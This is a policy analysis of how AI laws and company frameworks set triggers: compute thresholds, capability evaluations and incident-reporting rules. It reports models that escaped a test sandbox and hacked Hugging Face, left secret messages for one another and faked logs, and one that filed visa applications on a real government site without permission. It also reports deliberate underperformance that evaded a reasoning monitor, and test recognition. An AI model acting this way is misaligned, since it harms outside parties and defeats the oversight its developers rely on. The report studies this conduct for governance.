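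### Computation at the time of use

All of these rules exclude the compute used during inference, when a model can improve its answer to a hard problem by writing a long chain of reasoning or by choosing the best of many attempts.

Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^13 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Using 100,000 tokens of reasoning raises the figure to 7.4 × 10^15. The extra reasoning may produce a much better answer, but it doesn't change the model's training compute, which is still 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

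Adding this computation to the total wouldn't help much. Even the long answer takes only about two billionths of the compute used in training, too little to push a model across a threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the sum over all users can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, but that sum mostly measures how popular the model is. A threshold based on it would catch a chatbot that answers a billion easy questions but miss a model that one attacker runs for a week on a single hard target. To find out what a model can do with extra computation, somebody has to test it with a generous amount.

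### Anthropic's disclosure

Companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so for most of 2026 outsiders could only guess which models the American laws covered. On 4 December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people had been overestimating how much training compute his company used. According to a Chinese news report on his statement, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. The models below that amount included some that had advanced the frontier of AI capability.

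backslashN (2026), citing a follow-up post in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that McCandlish's figures already include reinforcement learning, so a broader count would not change the result much. Vladimir Nesov points out in the same LessWrong thread that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26.

Nesov's estimates show how hard it is for even an unusually careful outsider to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. He had guessed from chips and prices that the Claude Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the Californian threshold. After the disclosure, he thought several of these models were probably below the threshold, and he revised his assumptions about the number format, the size of the models and how efficiently the chips ran.

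In 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the remark on his blog. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger. Many of those later models were evidently much more capable, yet stayed under 10^26 FLOP.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who similarly says that gains in compute efficiency account for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. If they are right, compute will become a worse guide to capability even if every developer counts it honestly. Anthropic may have measured its compute perfectly and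 without trying to avoid the law, and the threshold would still not cover the models.

In California, a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 is a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough it must publish a safety framework. But the framework, the transparency reports and the incident reports all concern frontier models, meaning those above the threshold. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but a less forthcoming company with equally efficient methods could release a leading model below the threshold and owe California no report on it. McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an intrusion at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules.

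Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish, of Anthropic, expects this to affect the company more than most others, because it believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their figures. He also accepts that a lower threshold would bring more Claude models under regulation. Some of the 2026 models must therefore lie between 10^25 and 10^26, where European law already presumes systemic risk.

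### Whether a rough filter is good enough

Sara Hooker, who then led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, with small models repeatedly overtaking much larger ones. She also argued that lawmakers were overestimating how well anyone could predict which skills would appear at which scale. She concluded that the thresholds, as governments had written them, were likely to fail.

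Heim and Koessler accept most of these facts. They call compute "a crude proxy" for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they agree that some models with little compute could be dangerous. But they argue that Hooker misjudges the threshold's purpose. They want it to serve as a first filter that picks out models for closer study. Tests of the model itself would then determine which safeguards it needs. If a regulator requires precautions based on compute alone, they say, the developer should be able to drop them once they prove unnecessary.

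They also argue that only training compute can serve as a first filter. Capability tests and risk estimates track the danger more closely, but they are expensive and come too late. The filter is meant to identify which models need an in-depth evaluation, so it can't require developers to evaluate every model in depth. A developer that cuts its compute to avoid the threshold will usually get a weaker model, which is partly what the regulator wanted.

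Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that it produces false alarms, because the developer of a harmless model that crosses the threshold only has to submit a notification and go through some tests, which the model then passes. It is a much weaker answer to the problem of misses, because a dangerous model below the threshold never reaches the second stage. The defence therefore works only if the threshold is low enough to catch nearly every model that matters, and the Claude models show that 10^26 no longer is.

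Heim and Koessler foresaw that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and capability, but they expected this to happen gradually, leaving regulators time to revise the threshold or add other measures. DeepSeek-V3 appeared within months of their paper, and by 2026 one of the leading developers was doing much of its frontier work below the American threshold. Hooker was closer to right about the speed of the change. Her evidence is a stronger argument against a fixed, high threshold than against using compute at all, because compute can still be measured early and inexpensively, as Heim and Koessler argued.

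### Covering developers instead of models

Lowering the threshold brings back the risk of covering companies that the high number was meant to exclude. In October 2026 David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He said Anthropic had written the bill and warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). As compute gets cheaper, a start-up with an ordinary product may well cross 10^25 FLOP.

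Regulators could regulate the largest developers as companies instead of deciding which of their models are big enough to cover. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). They suggested a company's spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A covered company would then have duties for how it develops and uses AI, including models it never releases.

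Basing the trigger on a company's revenue or spending would remove several of the counting problems. A covered company could not escape its duties by distilling a large model into a small one, shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, or finding a better algorithm. Regulators could also check the trigger more easily, because large companies already have audited accounts of their revenue and spending but no audited counts of FLOP.

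Revenue is a poor measure for a laboratory that has billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell. It also lags, since under SB 53 a company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 does not become a large developer until 2028. Spending reacts sooner. New York's original act used a spending threshold, covering developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute.

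SB 53 has a company-level test, but it applies only to companies that meet the compute test first. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trains excellent models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP therefore has no duties under the law. If the law instead covered any large company that trains general-purpose models above a much lower compute threshold, it would include this company and still exclude Sacks's start-up. Anthropic's recommendation of a 10^25 FLOP threshold for large developers is close to this design.

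In November 2026, California's government recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the Legislature agrees, training compute will matter much less in determining which companies are regulated.

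Company size is also a proxy for risk, and it misses a small company with a dangerous model. DeepSeek showed that a developer can match a much larger training run with a small fraction of the compute, and someone who modifies published weights may need hardly any money. In the findings at the start of SB 53 (AGORA's copy), the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day also pose a catastrophic risk. A company-level trigger can ensure that the biggest developers examine everything they build, but regulators still need a way to find out what other developers' models can do.

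## Measuring what a model can do

A capability evaluation tests what a finished model can do, often in a dangerous field such as cyberattack or biology, whereas training compute measures the computation used to build it. A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a company policy or law requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published policies built on such thresholds between September 2023 and May 2024. Their models have since approached or crossed several of these thresholds.

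### From a dangerous ability to a decision

The drafter first has to describe the ability that the rule guards against. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two levels in each field, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided, in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making one without human help.

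OpenAI assumes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, so it tests whether the model can work out why an experiment went wrong. Before each test, it chooses an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that the model may have reached the level. The table shows how GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did on the four tests for High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

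| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. This choice determines the result of the third test. With refusals counted as correct, Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution.

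The thresholds are rough. Three of them are set at a score that only about a fifth of human experts reached. OpenAI recruited only 12 experts for the last test, so that threshold is close to the third-best expert's score.

A company also needs a warning before a model becomes dangerous. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its "critical capability levels". In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google judged that the model hadn't reached the critical level but that a revised version might within months, so it began testing more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

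The alert threshold should be further below the danger level the faster models improve and the more slowly the company reacts. Suppose scores rise by 5 points a month, the company tests every three months, and safeguards take four months to build. In the worst case, a model passes the alert threshold just after a test, and the safeguards are ready seven months later. Scores rise by 35 points in that time, so an alert 10 points below the danger level would come far too late.

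Testers then have to try hard to draw the ability out, since an attacker will. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with the highest settings, the best supporting software and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may later find a better way to use the same model.

When a model crosses an indicative threshold at OpenAI, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can decide that the model has reached the level, decide that it hasn't, or ask for more research. The group then recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. OpenAI therefore both measures its own models and judges the results. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026,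 *OpenAI preparedness team*).

A model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework is vaguest about how good these safeguards must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the time of the 2025 revision, argues that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". A precise capability threshold is of limited use if the company can meet the resulting requirement with almost any safeguard.

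### Anthropic's precaution and its withdrawn promise

Anthropic's original policy matched levels of ability with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, although it hadn't established that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. Opus 4 was the first model for which Anthropic couldn't rule this out. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet.

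The safeguards included classifiers, smaller models that monitor conversations and block help with such weapons, and tighter security for the model's weights. They affected few ordinary users, so a false alarm would have done little harm. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, pointed out that the standard no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. When a company sets both the threshold and the safeguards it triggers, it can comply on time by weakening the safeguards.

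Anthropic had in effect begun to act whenever nobody could show that a model lacked an ability, instead of only when the model had it, which makes the company less likely to miss a model that has the ability. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI took a similar step that December, when it began planning as though its new models could pose a High risk.

According to GovAI, Anthropic had also made a more demanding promise to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It removed that commitment in February 2026, citing the ambiguity of its capability levels, slow government action and a political climate that had turned toward competitiveness. It also argued that one company could not achieve some of the safeguards for higher levels alone, such as security against the most capable states. Anthropic's Jared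 Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Chris Painter of METR told the same magazine he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without fixed thresholds, he argued, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Another objection is that a promise to pause matters most when a company would lose a lot by pausing. Competition is the main reason it would, so a promise that lapses under competition provides little protection.

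The ambiguity is the only one of Anthropic's reasons that is about measurement. With a perfect test, the company would have known exactly when to stop, but stopping alone would have hurt it just as much. Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July now relies largely on risk reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Since April, according to Anthropic's log of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers. This gives outsiders more to examine, but no result in a report requires the company to stop.

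### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Company frameworks gained some legal force in January 2026, when SB 53 began requiring large developers in California to follow the frameworks they publish. On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Its framework lists safeguards against misalignment (behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions) as a requirement for using such a model at large scale inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by going ahead without these safeguards.

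OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Based on related tests, it believed GPT-5.3-Codex didn't have this ability, and it said it was confident it had complied with the law.

The published text supports the critics. OpenAI's framework mentions long-range autonomy in its entry on High cyber capability, but only in the column describing the risk, not as a condition in the column of required safeguards. In another table, covering abilities it was still researching, OpenAI proposes a misalignment report for any model that is High or Critical in any tracked field. OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule, but a reader couldn't have known that. A drafter who wants a second condition to limit a duty should write it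 into the duty.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit Californian and European law. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, so the older document's wording still matters.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

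On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had crossed the threshold. It released Astra two days later.

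The evidence came mostly from experts, who gave Astra a target and then supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a copy of a widely used browser, which the experts found lacked some of the public version's protections. It needed another 12 hours to defeat the public version. It also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside testing company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

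The definition doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or what makes one "hardened", so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of it. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, which delayed its product.

The consequences were milder than the halt called for in the framework's text. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) instead describes the framework as requiring OpenAI to slow development until safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, but the company began that pause after an incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Smaller-scale training then continued under stricter controls, and the largest run restarted on 28 August, before OpenAI announced its final finding.

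The measures still had drawbacks. OpenAI estimated that monitoring required about 20 percent as much computing as the monitored models themselves used. At release, it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber functions. It also warned that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

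OpenAI judged these safeguards sufficient, and they may be. It may also have specified a Critical standard internally, but it has not published one that outsiders could use to check the safeguards. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists no revised Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

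The threshold made OpenAI disclose a dangerous ability and delay a release by several weeks. The company should have written the Critical standard in 2025, when no finished product's release depended on it.

### What can go wrong with a test

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In ExploitBench, a public test, models try to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired both tests it used to identify High ability in cybersecurity and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed an old threshold, but not how close the model is to the next one.

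Anthropic had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The model had saturated most of the automated tests of whether it could do an AI researcher's job, so Anthropic relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. They knew the work well, but a survey of a company's own staff is weak evidence for deciding whether that company must accept an expensive restriction.

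Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, because the model has seen the questions or answers during training. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then succeeded by using a different published flaw it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39 percent on it and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 11.5 percent, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a review of the release. Contamination may not explain the whole fall from 100 to 39 percent, since the new flaws may be harder and the two tests may score success differently. Astra still did far better than its predecessor on flaws it could not have memorized.

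Even unpublished test questions can contain clues to their answers. In a protein test that OpenAI has now retired, the model was given groups of five proteins and had to pick those that bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some earlier versions of Astra inferred that only one did from the phrase "single_true", which the testers had left in the name of a software setting.

Scores also depend on how much time, how many attempts and which tools the model gets. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of the tasks with one attempt and 68.7 percent with four, so a legal threshold of 60 percent would have covered it only if the rules allowed the extra attempts. Grading also affects scores. OpenAI had to add its own checks to another cyber test because the public grader didn't reliably detect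 whether a model had found the right flaw. If a provision names a test and a score but leaves these details to the developer, the developer can influence whether its model reaches the threshold.

Models increasingly recognize that they are in a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 41 percent of samples at a very high effort setting, compared with 28 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, the figure was 51 percent. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about how the model would behave outside them.

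The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar difficulty with the opposite result. Astra attacked outside software projects in some of the institute's simulations, but it often suspected that the situation wasn't real. The institute could not tell how much this suspicion explained the attacks. Both findings concern what a model chooses to do, but tests of what a model can do are also less reliable if it recognizes them, because it could hold back.

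Astra can deliberately underperform when told to. In one test, the instruction lowered its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge from 84.8 to 68.9 percent, below a threshold of 75. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch such behavior reliably.

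These experiments show that Astra can secretly underperform, but not that it does so unprompted. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI is nevertheless too confident about the model's limits, including its supposed inability to hide reasoning in ordinary text.

Contamination tends to cause false alarms, while too little effort by testers and deliberate underperformance by the model cause misses. Testers can adjust for open refusals by counting them as correct answers, but a deliberate wrong answer looks the same as ignorance. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. A drafter can allow for this by requiring a developer to show, with several kinds of evidence, that a dangerous ability is absent, and by giving outside testers more than a few days.

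### The AGI clause

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft contained a trigger based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed test. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft's license covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when such a system existed. The clause was meant to keep the most powerful technology from passing to a commercial partner.

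Phrases such as "highly autonomous" and "most economically valuable work" leave a great deal to judgment, and OpenAI's board, which was to make that judgment, had a stake in it. By declaring AGI, the board could have cut off Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, from future systems. As Microsoft's investment grew, eventually to about $13 billion, this uncertainty put more money at risk.

In 2023 the companies added a financial test. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in December 2024 that they had agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is a poor proxy for intelligence, because a company might earn $100 billion from a popular assistant that falls well short of human ability, or nothing from a brilliant system it never releases. The test also concerned profits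 that the systems could generate in future, so someone would still have had to forecast them and defend that forecast against the other side's.

Under a new agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The companies announced no criteria for the panel to use. The agreement made less depend on the panel's decision by extending Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, with no date on which the payments would otherwise end.

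In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the remaining trigger with dates. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, with a cap on the total. Microsoft's license is no longer exclusive but still runs through 2032. OpenAI had never declared AGI, so the panel had no declaration to verify.

This change was sensible for the payments, since both companies can now plan around a known date and a maximum cost. But if OpenAI builds AGI before 2032, Microsoft will have a license to use it, which the original clause was supposed to prevent.

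## Counting incidents and harm

Lawmakers use training compute and test scores to predict harm. A provision can instead take effect after harm has happened or nearly happened. A severity trigger takes effect after one event that is serious enough, such as a death. A count trigger takes effect when smaller events reach a certain number or rate, such as five reports in a year or two per million hours of use.

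A severity trigger can be set without knowing how many accidents are normal, but it usually takes effect only after people have been harmed. A count trigger can give an earlier warning and suits harm that builds up through many small incidents, but it is little help with rare disasters. Ten years without a disaster is still consistent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of about three per decade. A regulator has to count near misses to learn anything sooner.

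### What companies must report

SB 53 relies on severity. The statute defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four things:

- unauthorized access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior

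A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

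A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. But the shorter deadline applies only to an existing critical safety incident, which in most cases means that somebody has already died or been injured, so it may not cover a model that is about to hurt people for the first time.

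| Law | Events covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents, under a law very similar to California's | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" |

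The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models defines "undue delay" in days. A company that signs it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The five-day deadline applies to serious breaches even if they injure no one.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the models had reasoned that the site might hold the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and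 stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its tests.

OpenAI published an account and let outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research examine part of what had happened. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local, Pho (2026) reports that the investigators could study only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or response. California's attorney general announced a separate investigation.

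The intrusion was the first widely known case of AI models breaking into another company on their own. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a California State Assembly committee that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state under SB 53.

### Which definition kept it out

Snow's remark could refer to the harm in the definition of an incident or to the 10^26 operations in the definition of a frontier model. Under the statute, the harm definition is enough to answer most of the question, regardless of how much compute OpenAI used. Nobody reported a death or injury, which rules out the clauses on stolen weights and loss of control. Nothing suggests damage near $1 billion, so the catastrophe clause doesn't apply.

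The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Mission Local reports that METR found the models had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion applies only to the deception clause, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

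The clause also requires that the deception show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that hides its activity while it attacks an outside company plausibly meets that requirement. The METR report came out in late August, after the hearing, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. A developer that knew could still have argued that the event fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The clause doesn't specify how much the risk must rise, and the developer is the first to judge whether it has risen enough.

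The compute definition might also have excluded the event. All four clauses apply only to frontier models, and a California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said the intrusion fell outside the rules because of the 10^26 threshold, but he works for a competitor that cannot see OpenAI's figures. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm his explanation without knowing the training compute of the models involved. The unreleased model is even harder to classify, because a model partway through training may not have passed 10^26 yet.

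The state's statements point more toward harm. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that lawmakers did not mean SB 53 to require a report every time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem, which is an argument about the type of event. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed. Her remark is consistent with either definition. According to the Governor of California's announcement, the state's November report recommends both wider incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies. These recommendations address both gaps but don't establish which one decided this case.

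The harm definition alone therefore excluded the intrusion, except for an arguable claim under the deception clause, and the compute definition may have ruled out that claim too. If the models were trained with less than 10^26 operations, the gap is much larger than this case suggests, because SB 53 would not have required a report even if they had killed 60 people.

Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill also set a threshold of 10^26 operations, along with a cost of more than $100 million. If he is right, the models were above the compute threshold, and SB 53 did not cover the intrusion because of how it defines harm.

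In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But European rules don't require an independent investigation, so the regulator may have only the developer's account of what went wrong.

### A definition built around the last accident

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had not supported until after the governor signed it. Under the proposal, the law would cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

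The word "could" is the most useful part of OpenAI's proposal, because a report would no longer require injury or a billion dollars in damage. The reference to training and evaluation changes less than it seems to, because SB 53 already requires reports on sufficiently serious incidents from internal use. The proposal also keeps the term "frontier models", so models trained with less than 10^26 operations would remain exempt unless the state changed that definition too.

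OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face intrusion closely but other incidents less well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test could not load a practice copy of a US government form and used the real State Department website instead, filing 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department said its systems were never compromised. OpenAI's definition would probably not have covered this incident, although a regulator would want to know that a model had acted on a live government site without permission.

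A broader definition of a reportable incident would cover any unauthorized action that a model takes on an outside party's systems. The usual objection is that this would produce many minor reports, but reporting is a small burden, and a drafter can set a low threshold for it and a much higher one for halting a model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the purpose of SB 53 as generating evidence about AI risks for later policy. A law that requires reports only after a catastrophe generates very little of that evidence.

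The federal government moved in the same direction in October, when a new White House task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a defense official in charge of designing the process, and federal agencies published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. At the end of November, companies still decided how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

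### The statistics of a count

Once small incidents are reportable, a drafter may want to act on their number. Suppose two reports a year are normal and a duty begins if there are five or more. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of exactly k reports in a year follows the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

If reports follow a Poisson distribution with an average of two a year (λ = 2), the chance of four or fewer in a year is about 94.7 percent. A trigger set at five reports would therefore go off by chance in about 5 percent of years. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 42 percent, even if the danger has not increased.

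Suppose that true incidents triple while the share that companies report falls by half. The expected count rises from two to only three (2 × 3 × ½), and the trigger acts in only about 18 percent of years. If companies had kept reporting the same share, the expected count would have been six and the trigger would have acted in 71 percent of years.

| Reports needed | Normal year (2 expected) | Incidents triple, reporting unchanged (6 expected) | Incidents triple, reporting halves (3 expected) |
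|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 85% | 35% |
| 5 | 5% | 71% | 18% |
| 6 | 2% | 55% | 8% |

Counting reports over three years reduces errors caused by chance more than moving the threshold does. A threshold of 11 reports in three years gives a false alarm about 4 percent of the time and detects a tripling of incidents 97 percent of the time if the share of incidents reported stays the same. If that share halves, the threshold detects the tripling only 29 percent of the time, even after the regulator has waited three years.

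The Poisson formula also understates the chance of a false alarm when incidents come in groups, as they may when thousands of copies of one model share a flaw. If one flaw appears a year on average and each flaw produces two reports, the average is still two reports a year, but the chance of five or more in a year rises from 5 to 8 percent.

Groups also make it unclear what to count. Bloomberg counted three models in the Hugging Face intrusion, while Mission Local counted about 700 agents (separate working copies). The intrusion also involved more than 17,000 automated actions. A regulator could call it one incident or 700. Anthropic's 20 visa applications could be one incident, two or 20. A threshold of five incidents is unclear until the provision defines an incident, for example as all events with the same cause that a developer discovers within 30 days.

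### Use and reporting

A count can also rise because more people use the product. Suppose an AI agent causes 20 incidents in 10 million hours of use, then 30 incidents in 30 million hours the next year. The count has risen by half, but the rate has fallen from two to one per million hours. A rate is the better trigger when the concern is how safe a product is to use, and a count is better when the concern is total harm to society.

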